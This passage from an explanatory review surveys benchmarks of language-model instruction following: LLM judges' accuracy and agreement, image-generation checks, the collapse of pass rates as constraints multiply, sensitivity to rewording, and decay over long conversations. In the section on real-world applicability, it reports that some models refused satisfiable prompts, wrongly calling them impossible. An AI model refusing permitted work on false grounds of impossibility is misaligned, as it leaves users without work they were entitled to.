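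He and colleagues dealt with this by improving the judge and adding two criteria to every rubric, one requiring a clean response without self-evaluation and the other a complete final sentence. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments. Still, the invitation they present as the better one contains two mistakes that a short program would have caught. It has ten exclamation marks, and it puts "DRAGONS" in capitals in the first paragraph, where the prompt ruled capitals out.

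### Polished answers that disobey

A judge might be impressed by good writing and overlook a broken instruction. LLMBar, the benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), tested this by having judges choose between a response that follows the instruction and one that does not. In some of the adversarial pairs, a weaker model answered the real instruction and a stronger model answered a similar but different one, so the wrong response tended to look better. For example, if a user asked for a birthday message, the judge might have to choose between a clumsy birthday message and an elegant anniversary message. On the adversarial pairs, judges built on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance. GPT-4 did better but trailed human experts by a wide margin.

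Those models are long out of date, and newer tests use responses with natural mistakes instead of planted traps. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 3,486 verdicts, each about one response and one criterion. A panel of four models labelled the easy cases unanimously. The hard cases were those on which the panel stayed divided, and two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had to agree on their labels. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample.

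The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge that marks every criterion as met gets 50%. On the hard cases, GPT-4o scored 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, barely better than that. GPT-5.1 reached 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. The highest score was 84.8%, from o3, which helped to set the answers. These figures overstate how often judges err in ordinary grading, because the hard set contains only cases on which a panel of models had already disagreed. On the easy cases, GPT-4o scored 84.4%.

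Over both sets, o3-mini correctly judged 88.6% of limits on quantity, but only 79.0% of criteria on tone, 78.4% on topic scope and 77.6% on persona. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% when it explained its reasoning and considered one criterion at a time, compared with 70.4% when it worked through the whole rubric at once. Judging each criterion separately requires one call per criterion, which is presumably why AdvancedIF's judge gets the whole rubric together.

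Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, also looked at partly met constraints. Human annotators labelled 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met by responses from a small model. One constraint was to write two sentences without the letter "e", and the model's second sentence was "A fox hops near a lone tree". Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right label most often, for 85.8% of the constraints. This is only slightly better than always answering "met", which would be right 85.0% of the time because 555 of the 653 constraints were met.

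Macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, separates real judges more clearly from an imaginary one that always answers "met". Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 0.637, while the imaginary judge would score about 0.31. The judges were good at recognising met constraints, worse at unmet ones and worst at partly met ones, which they labelled "met" more often than "partly met". Their verdicts also changed from run to run. Over five runs on the same material, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent labels to 2.9% of the constraints without reasoning and 14.1% with it, even though reasoning made it more accurate.

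Neither benchmark isolates the effect of polished writing as LLMBar did. Both show that current judges miss many broken instructions, but this may be because the judges lack information, not because good writing misleads them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the company Hosho, varied what three judges could see on seven benchmarks. What a judge could see mattered more than which judge they used, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that could see the user's request but not the constraints, the new answers followed instructions worse than the originals. A shop that checks its chatbot's replies should therefore show the judge the system prompt too.

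### One set of answers, three judges

Most benchmarks use a single judge, so a reader cannot tell how much a score depends on that choice. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, a different team from the one behind HAD, measured it in November 2026. They took the responses of 14 models to 1,471 tasks with rubrics and had three judges grade them all. These are some of the resulting task-level pass rates:

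| Model graded | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| Average of all 14 | 68.1% | 61.2% | 64.3% |

With three judges, a model's score differed by 7.1 points on average, and by up to 8.7, between the most lenient judge and the strictest. The judges still ranked the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 (1 means identical rankings). A rubric score is therefore useful for comparing models graded by the same judge, but it means little on its own, and a difference between scores from different judges may be due to the judges rather than the models.

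Agreement on single criteria looks high at first, since any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of them. But programs had decided about a fifth of the criteria, and on those the judges could not differ. On the rest, agreement was 93% to 94%. Most criteria also pass whoever grades them, so two judges would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give. Suppose two judges each pass 900 of 1,000 criteria and agree on 930:

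| | Judge B: met | Judge B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: met | 865 | 35 |
| Judge A: not met | 35 | 65 |

If the judges decided independently, both would pass a criterion with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.61. In the table, judge A found 100 broken instructions, but judge B confirmed only 65 of them.

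The kappas ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, which Xu, Chen and colleagues call moderate agreement. They suggest that the disagreements average out over thousands of criteria, which would explain the stable rankings. That averaging doesn't help a copywriter who wants to know whether one summary is formal enough. The judges in this comparison graded all of a rubric's criteria in a single call, and they might have agreed more often if they had graded each criterion separately. When Pan and colleagues switched to grading one criterion at a time, with reasoning, the gap between the highest and lowest of three judges' scores for the same responses shrank from 25 points to 12.

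Judges might also favour their own work. GPT-OSS 120B scored itself 2.8 points above the average of the other two judges, but it exceeded their average by even more for two unrelated weak models, so Xu, Chen and colleagues found no clear sign of self-preference. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are less reassuring. It scored itself about 8 points above the other judges' average, its largest margin for any model. The margin was nearly as large for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same model family, and about 5 points for the two Gemini models. Favouritism could explain this pattern, but so could a real difference in taste.

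### Questions about pictures

Researchers first used this method on images. *TIFA* (2023) has 4,000 image descriptions and 25,000 questions about what the pictures should contain. A vision model takes each generated picture and answers the questions about it. The image generators of the time were good at common objects, animals and colours, but they struggled to combine several objects and place them correctly.

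GenEval, another benchmark from 2023, uses an object detector instead of questions. The detector finds the objects in a picture, and other software checks their number, colour and position. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared GenEval's judgments with more than 23,000 human ones. The two scores were within three points of each other for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image the GenEval score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%. The detector's mistakes hid much of the improvement in image generators. For example, it had been trained on photographs that mostly show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them, so it could miss a table that a newer model drew differently.

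GenEval 2, the successor to GenEval, returns to asking questions about each picture. It divides each of its 800 prompts into three to ten elements. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven: two numbers, two objects, a colour, a material and a position. A picture with five bicycles gets six of the seven right but still contradicts the prompt. Human judges found that the best of eight models got every element right in only 35.8% of the pictures. Kamath and colleagues expect simple questions about single elements to lose less accuracy than other methods as image styles change, but they recommend regular checks against human opinion. As a precaution, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image generators, reports GenEval 2 scores from both the official vision model and a second one that answers the same questions.

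Vision models are still unreliable on hard questions, such as how many dice a crowded picture contains. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) break these questions into steps. Software draws a box around each die, a vision model checks the boxes, and a program counts them and adds up the numbers on the dice. On 117 questions of this kind, this method agreed with people 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a vision model given the unmarked picture.

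In October 2026, the best image generator on GenOlympiad's 801 prompts, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of its graded pictures. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the pictures, scored 40.5%. Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, and some test knowledge or arithmetic as much as instruction following. One calls for 23 dice that add up to 131, so a generator has to find suitable numbers before drawing them. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, so many of its failures probably came from working out what to draw rather than from drawing it. The scores also leave out pictures that the software could not mark up reliably. This happened more often with weaker generators, so their scores are too high if the missing pictures were mostly bad.

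## Why several instructions are harder than one

Most prompts in IFEval and IFBench have only one or two constraints. The lamp request has four, and a shop chatbot's system prompt may have dozens. As constraints are added, a model's chance of meeting all of them falls much faster than its chance of meeting any particular one.

### How the two pass rates separate

Suppose a test has m prompts with k constraints each. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the output for prompt i meets constraint j, and 0 if it does not. The two pass rates are then:

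task-level pass rate = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

constraint-level pass rate = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product Πⱼ sᵢⱼ is 1 if the output meets every constraint and 0 if it fails any. With one constraint per prompt, the task-level and constraint-level rates are the same. With more than one, the task-level rate can be lower but never higher.

The size of the gap depends on how the failures are spread across outputs. Suppose a model answers 100 requests like the lamp request and meets 90% of the 400 constraints, which leaves 40 failures. If ten outputs break all four constraints, the other 90 pass, but if 40 outputs break one constraint each, only 60 pass. If the failures are independent, meaning that breaking one constraint doesn't change the chance of breaking another, the task-level rate falls between these extremes, at 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

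With independent failures, the task-level pass rate would fall like this:

| Constraint-level rate | 1 constraint | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 43% | 28% |

To pass 90% of prompts with eight constraints, such a model would have to meet each constraint 98.7% of the time.

### Earlier tests with growing numbers of constraints

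*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added constraints to a request one at a time, up to five. For example, a request for five films becomes one for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The paper reported both pass rates, as the "hard" and "soft" satisfaction rates. All 13 models did substantially worse as the number of constraints increased, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 met only about three in a row on average.

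*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave ten models up to ten instructions at once and found that the number of instructions alone predicted the task-level rate with an error of about 10%. According to Kutomanov's review, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), the study also found that on prompts with ten instructions, an LLM judge passed 65.7% of the outputs, while programs passed 21.3%. FollowBench used an LLM judge to grade its open-ended answers, which is risky when there are many constraints.

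Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested many more instructions at once, though of a simpler kind. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Some models, such as o3, were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start.

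Newer models do much better on that test. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated it with longer lists. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that current models included all 500 words, and that GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words at nearly every list length up to 5,000. But DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half the words at 2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 left out nearly half at 5,000.

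These rates measure success on individual constraints, and success rates for whole tasks are lower. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks about 50 of them. The same caution applies to Kutomanov's own experiment, in which he gave GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text. He estimated that it could apply 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy. If each rule applied once and failures were independent, the model would get all 37 right only about 15% of the time.

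### From one constraint to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) introduced Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark whose prompts each combine one to twelve of 36 constraint types, all checked by programs. In one prompt, the model must write a short essay on renewable energy without the letter "e". The essay must have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no word longer than eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

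Random combinations of constraints are often impossible to satisfy, so the software that builds the prompts rejects known conflicts, such as a banned letter that appears in a required word. At twelve constraints, it rejected about 98% of combinations. Vasileva also shuffled the constraints within each prompt, and their order made almost no difference.

She tested 15 models from eight families, with nearly 370,000 checks in total. The average constraint-level pass rate followed a simple formula:

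constraint-level pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint therefore reduced the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. With eight constraints, models met 40.7% of individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. With twelve, they met every constraint in 1.4% of prompts.

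The average hides large differences between models. The table gives the constraint-level rates of four models at different numbers of constraints, and the number at which each model's task-level rate first fell below 50%.

| Model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Task-level rate below 50% from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 constraints |
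| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 constraints |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 constraints |

GPT-5.5 was the strongest model, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer. Vasileva's fitted curve declines smoothly. Each added constraint removes about 31% of the remaining successes, so there is no particular number of constraints at which a model suddenly fails. She nevertheless calls the decline a phase transition, the term for an abrupt change like water freezing.

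The type of constraint also matters. Across all models and prompt sizes, outputs avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but had the exact number of sentences only 54% of the time. In the lamp request, the output is therefore more likely to break the three-sentence limit than the ban on "innovative". With each added constraint, structural constraints such as exact counts also lost about twice as large a share of their initial pass rate as constraints on particular words and letters. Many of the failures were near misses. When a prompt required every word to be different, only 28% of outputs passed, although the average score with partial credit was 79%.

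### Constraints spread over a conversation

Xu, Chen and colleagues built ComplexIF, the November 2026 benchmark whose judges the previous section compared, to test whether models follow constraints that arrive during a conversation. They took real requests from older datasets and used a language model to remove any requirements on the form of the answer. Another model planned a conversation of four to ten user messages about each topic. The researchers then added one to three of IFBench's constraints to the messages, always putting the first in the opening message. The tested model receives the conversation, with the earlier replies already written, and must write a final reply that meets every constraint.

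To remove impossible tasks, the team had a strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, write up to eight final replies to each conversation. They kept a task only if at least one reply met all the constraints, so the strong model may have failed a kept task seven times out of eight. After balancing the types of constraint, the team had 1,245 tasks that programs could check, along with the 1,471 rubric tasks.

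In one conversation, a user asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence starts the next. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an otherwise well-linked poem, but it failed because one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light".

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest task-level rate of the 14 models on these tasks, 48.4%, and the average was 25.1%. Both pass rates appear below by number of constraints:

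| | 1 constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, task level | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, task level | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, task level | 19.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Average of all 14, task level | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Average of all 14, constraint level | 33.4% | 40.1% | 37.6% |

With three constraints, most models passed about a third as many tasks as with one, whether their pass rate with one was high or low. The two Gemini models passed about half as many.

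The average constraint-level rate did not fall as it did in Vasileva's benchmark, where it dropped from 71% to 61% between one and three constraints. The solvability filter is a likely reason. It keeps a three-constraint task only if a model has met all three constraints in one reply, so it probably removes many combinations that include a very hard constraint. The remaining constraints may be easier on average, which would hide some of the effect of adding more. Xu, Chen and colleagues conclude that adding constraints does not make each one harder to satisfy. Their rubric tasks, which have up to 20 criteria, support this, since models met 84% to 93% of the criteria regardless of task size. But these tasks went through the same kind of filter, so they may hide the effect too.

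### Whether failures are independent

Vasileva argues that failures are nearly independent, so the rate of meeting every constraint in a task is roughly the product of the rates for the individual constraints. Using the overall average in place of each individual rate gives the wrong answer. At eight constraints the average rate was 40.7%, and 0.407⁸ is less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%.

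Some of this gap comes from averaging over very different models. If one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets none, their average is 40%, which gives an expected pass rate of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%, on prompts with eight constraints. But the first model would pass 17% of those prompts, so the two together would pass about 8%. The same effect appears in Vasileva's data. Raising each of the 15 models' own rates to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5.

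The rest of the gap, from 1.5% to 5.7%, must arise within individual models. Some prompts are harder than others, since one set of eight constraints may consist mostly of required and forbidden words and another mostly of exact counts. A refusal also tends to fail many constraints at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer outputs. An output that has met seven constraints probably came from a strong model with an easy prompt, so its chance of meeting the eighth is much higher than 41%.

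GPT-5.5's results show this effect without averaging over models. Given six constraints per task, it met 85.8% of them, so if failures were independent, it would meet all six in 40% of tasks. It actually met all six in at least 50%.

Vasileva's main evidence for independence is the correlation between failures on pairs of constraints, measured separately for each model. A correlation of 0 means failing one constraint makes failing the other no more or less likely, and 1 means the two always fail together. The average over 601 pairs was only 0.067. Pairs that depend on the same feature of the text had the highest correlations. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, had a correlation of 0.50, because one missing sentence breaks both. Only one pair had a correlation below −0.05. If meeting one constraint often prevented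 a model from meeting another, there would be more such pairs.

Even weak correlations matter when there are many constraints. In the beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated yes/no results, a correlation of 0.067 would raise GPT-5.5's chance of meeting all eight constraints from 17% to 24%. Vasileva's direct comparison with independence is less useful. Models beat its prediction by 26 points on prompts with one constraint, where correlation between constraints can't matter, so that prediction must have been too low. It presumably used pass rates averaged over prompts with different numbers of constraints.

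Xu, Chen and colleagues also tested the independence assumption, and all their models did better than it predicts. On average, success rates exceeded the prediction by 3 points at two constraints and by 6 points at three, where the actual rate was about double the prediction. The researchers attribute this to shared difficulty. Of the 1,168 tasks in this analysis, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models and 4% by all of them. Multiplication therefore gives a reasonable but pessimistic estimate, provided that the starting rate comes from one model and from prompts with the same number of constraints.

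### Planning, reasoning and retries

Vasileva tried three ways to improve the results, each on three models. In the first, the prompt told the model to plan before writing. She compared this with a control that had the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but no instruction to plan. Planning did not help overall. GPT-5.5's task-level rate fell below 50% at seven constraints with the plan and at eight without it. With a larger output limit and no plan, DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from three constraints to five before falling below 50%.

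In the second experiment, each model received its own output and a request to check and revise it. The task-level rate did not change for Claude Opus 4.7, but it rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The third experiment gave each model five attempts and counted a success if any of them met every constraint. If attempts were independent, a model that passes 30% of the time would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least once in five tries. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, less than half of the 51 to 54 expected if attempts were independent. The five attempts almost always produced different texts, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. Retrying also requires a way to recognise the successful attempt. A program can count sentences, but the lamp's user would have to judge the tone of each version.

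Xu, Chen and colleagues found clear gains from built-in reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. On the program-checked tasks, turning reasoning on raised the task-level rate from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. GPT-OSS 120B improved from 12.7% at low effort to 23.1% at high effort. Reasoning also lengthened the Qwen models' responses considerably, from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. In the main comparison, the Claude and Gemini models ran with reasoning on and nearly all the others with it off, so the average of 25.1% understates what the others can do.

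The two studies can be reconciled because telling a model to plan is a small change to the prompt, whereas reasoning lets it write thousands of extra tokens to draft and check an answer. DeepSeek's improvement with a larger output limit also suggests the extra space matters. But reasoning does not help with every constraint. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared IFEval results with reasoning on and off for five sizes of Qwen3. Reasoning consistently lowered the pass rate on some types of constraint and had no stable effect on sentence-count limits.

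### How far the results apply to ordinary requests

Few people ask for an essay without the letter "e" or with an exact number of characters. Vasileva calls her twelve-constraint prompts a stress test and estimates that real systems usually combine two to six broad constraints. Some have more, such as the AI agents in *AGENTIF* (2025), whose instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested on these instructions followed fewer than 30% of them completely.

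Tests with more practical constraints show the same general decline. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used up to 20 constraints typical of real applications. Nearly all models did distinctly worse above 15 constraints, but results fluctuated between 7 and 15, apparently because the combination of constraints mattered more than their number. In programming, *SWE-IF* (2025) found that most advanced models completed fewer than half of the tasks with three or more instructions.

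ComplexIF's rubric tasks may be the closest to everyday use because they cover requirements such as tone, persona and scope. Models met 90.6% of these criteria, averaged over three judges of differing strictness. The average task-level pass rate, however, fell from 75.7% with one to three criteria to 28.3% with 15 to 20, although only 24 tasks had that many. People making ordinary requests can therefore expect much higher pass rates than Vasileva's averages, but the rates should still fall as they add requirements.

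Her benchmark also counts open refusals as failures, although they are not prompt contradictions. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed a prompt that was possible to satisfy, they refused about half the time, often on the grounds that the request could not be done. When the prompt banned a letter, refusals made up about 90% of these two models' failures. Across all the possible prompts, refusals made up 17% of GPT-5.5's failures and less than 1% of the Llama models' failures.

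Technical problems account for other failures. Vasileva asked models to put their final text between answer tags so that the verifiers could ignore everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%. When the tags were missing, the verifiers graded the whole response, including any reasoning, which could contain a banned letter or add to the word count. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with the usual limit of 4,096 output tokens and second with 16,384. Vasileva reports the higher rank. In an earlier version of the benchmark, about 10% of recorded failures were verifier errors. She has since corrected many of these but not all.

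These problems cannot explain the whole decline. Llama 3.1 405B always used the tags and almost never refused, yet its constraint-level rate fell from 62.4% with one constraint to 43.0% with eight. Some outputs also passed when they should have failed. When a prompt required code blocks, 82% of the passing outputs had empty ones.

Real users sometimes write contradictory constraints, so Vasileva included some deliberately impossible prompts. When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, models used the required words 73% to 100% of the time and obeyed the letter ban at most 7% of the time.

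Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, and the limits seem to be rising quickly. Vasileva found that the task-level rate fell below 50% at two constraints for GPT-5.2 but not until seven for GPT-5.5. Part of that improvement came from fewer refusals, so the comparison overstates how much better GPT-5.5 is at combining constraints.

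## Whether obedience survives rewording and long conversations

A pass rate is an average over many prompts, so it is a poor guide to whether a user can depend on a model for a particular job. Of two models that each pass 80% of a test, one may always fail at the same kind of task, which its users will soon notice and work around. The other may occasionally fail at any kind of task, depending on how the user phrases the request.

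Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, propose a measure that separates such models. They give a model k slightly different versions of a request, which they call cousin prompts, and count the request as a success only if the model passes all k. For n requests:

reliable@k = (1/n) Σᵢ Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is 1 if the output for version j of request i meets every constraint, and 0 otherwise. With one version per request, reliable@1 is the ordinary task-level pass rate. The table gives invented results for five requests, each in four versions.

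| Request | Versions that model A passes | Versions that model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp summary | 4 | 3 |
| Packing list | 4 | 3 |
| Recipe | 4 | 3 |
| Birthday message | 4 | 3 |
| Cover letter | 0 | 4 |
| Average pass rate | 80% (16 of 20) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| reliable@4 | 80% (4 of 5) | 20% (1 of 5) |

Someone using model A needs to write their own cover letters but can rely on the model for other tasks. Someone using model B has to check nearly every output, because a prompt may fail even if a similarly worded one worked before.

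### Making the cousin prompts

Dong and colleagues first took 48 IFEval prompts and varied the requested length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. The results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose and fell erratically. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many prompts fail, although the second limit is easier to meet.

The full IFEval++ benchmark has nine cousins for each of IFEval's 541 prompts. A language model writes three cousins in each of three ways. One IFEval prompt, for example, asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. A rephrased cousin makes the same request in other words. A cousin with a distractor adds a compatible requirement that isn't scored, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. A reconfigured cousin changes the constraint itself, for instance to "around 450 words". If the constraint has no number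 to change, as with a request for JSON, the language model writes a new task that needs the same format.

A language model that writes test prompts will sometimes write ones that are impossible to follow or that the verifier would grade wrongly. A second model, which is given the verifier's code, therefore checks each cousin prompt. When the researchers planted faults in 3,000 prompts, this checker caught 2,997 of them. The researchers also repaired some of IFEval's original prompts, including one that told models to repeat a sentence containing commas and to use no commas.

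### What small changes cost

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open, with strict scoring. The table shows four of them, with results from December 2025. Each of the three middle columns covers the original prompt and three cousins of one type, and the last column covers the original and all nine cousins.

| Model | Original only | With rephrased | With distractors | With reconfigured | All ten |
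|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable model overall, and Llama 3.3 70B was the most reliable open model. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, had the largest drop, which the paper gives as 61.8%. That figure is relative to its original score, which fell about 36 percentage points, from 58.0% to 22.2%. GPT-5's drop, calculated the same way, was 18.3%.

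Part of every drop occurs simply because passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independent of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It passed all ten more often than that, so its failures must cluster on certain requests, as they do for model A.

Chance also affects the results, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Dong and colleagues measured this by running four models ten times on each original prompt. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten runs for 85.6% of the prompts, while it passed all ten cousin prompts for 71.0%. Roughly a third of its drop therefore occurs even when the prompt stays the same, and the rest comes from changing the prompt.

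Rephrasing alone did little harm to the strong models. Three rewordings lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 3.2. Adding requirements or changing numbers lowered both scores more, although the added requirements were meant to be compatible with the rest of the prompt. A user of a strong model probably doesn't need to worry about exact wording, but has reason to recheck the output after adding even a harmless-looking request.

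Reliability also depends on the type of constraint. Across six of the stronger models, the average pass rate for limits on the number of sentences was 86.2% on single prompts but 55.4% when every cousin prompt had to pass. For forbidden words, the rates were 94.3% and 69.8%. Requests for a title almost always passed, at 99.1% and 96.0%, while requests to write entirely in capitals had the lowest rates, at 79.7% and 38.7%.

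The ranking of models also changes. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts, with 84.3%, but seventh on all ten versions, with 61.6%. Qwen3-8B did better on the originals, with 87.6%, and worse on all ten, with 58.8%. On these figures, Qwen3-8B is still the better choice for a single request, but Gemma might be better for a shop that fills in the same template for hundreds of products, each with a different length limit.

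Asking models to obey doesn't seem to help. A system prompt that encouraged them to follow instructions well brought no improvement, and some that assigned a persona lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. Two models' own estimates of whether they would succeed were little better than guesses. The most effective remedy was to generate several outputs and use a program to pick one that passed its checks. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both beat Llama 3.3 70B's single-attempt score. Retrying only works if a program can check whether an output is good.

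These figures measure only whether replies follow instructions, because IFEval++ does not check whether they are true or useful. The figures also all come from single prompts, whereas many users state an instruction once and then talk to the model for an hour.

### How an early instruction gets lost

Suppose a copywriter opens a conversation by asking for product summaries in exactly three sentences, then pastes in one product data sheet after another. The eighth summary may have four sentences. The application sends the model the whole conversation each time, so the instruction is usually still there, even though people call this forgetting. The instruction disappears only when the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in, and the application drops the oldest messages.

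A later message can also override the three-sentence limit. If the copywriter asks for a detailed explanation of the lock's warranty, they may want more than three sentences, and the model has to work out whether the limit applies again to the next product. The copywriter may also change the limit by writing "five sentences from now on", after which a three-sentence summary is a prompt contradiction. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer interactions, concludes that failures in conversation often come from weak control over clarification, structure and the priority of instructions, as well as from missing knowledge.

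Early tests of obedience across a conversation were short. Multi-IF, from 2024, extended IFEval's prompts to three turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it) and translated them, producing 4,501 conversations in several languages. MultiChallenge, from 2025, used longer conversations to look for failures such as forgetting an earlier instruction. It graded only the model's reply to the last message, using a rubric specific to each conversation. Neither test could measure how obedience changes over dozens of turns.

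### Fifty turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each for *SEQUOR*. They used a language model to extract the constraints for these conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky", from a collection of a million real chats from 2023. Three judges helped to filter the constraints. Each one had to suit most tasks, be objective enough for the judges to agree on, and require something that models don't do anyway, which ruled out "Answer in proper English". This left 1,446 constraints.

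A language model wrote the user messages. For each of 200 invented personas, it planned a day of activities and wrote 50 questions the person might ask that day. The conversations reuse these questions but introduce constraints in different ways. In some, one or three constraints apply from the first message onward. In others, a new constraint appears every five or ten turns, and depending on the conversation, it either replaces the previous one or is added to it, up to a maximum of three. The remaining conversations mix additions and replacements at random.

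An LLM judge decided whether each reply met every constraint then in force. Accuracy fell in every case between the first turn and the last, on average over ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite:

| Constraints | Average drop from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% |
| Three, from the start | 38% |
| One, rising to three | 63% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% |

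The paper's abstract gives smaller figures for some of these, such as 11% for a single constraint. Those figures seem to describe Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model. Its accuracy fell by 25% when it was given three constraints at the start and by 40% when they were added one at a time.

Part of the 63% drop occurs because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. But from the point when the third constraint was added, models also did worse than they did at the same point in conversations that gave all three in the first message. Spreading instructions over several messages seems to make them harder to follow.

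Whenever a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A model can therefore still obey a new instruction late in a long conversation, but it follows that instruction less reliably as more turns pass. This decline was faster after a replacement than at the start of the conversation. Repeating an instruction every few turns might keep it working, though Canaverde and colleagues tested only new constraints, not reminders.

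The decline is more trustworthy than the scores. In a test on answers written to satisfy or violate a constraint, the judge flagged 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the answers meant to comply. Some of those answers may really have been faulty, since the researchers inspected only a sample. But if the rejections were all wrong and independent of one another, a perfect model would pass only about 69% of turns with three constraints. Gemini's accuracy of below 60% at turn 50 with three constraints is therefore less bad than it looks. However, the judge scored each reply separately, so its strictness doesn't explain why accuracy fell from turn to turn.

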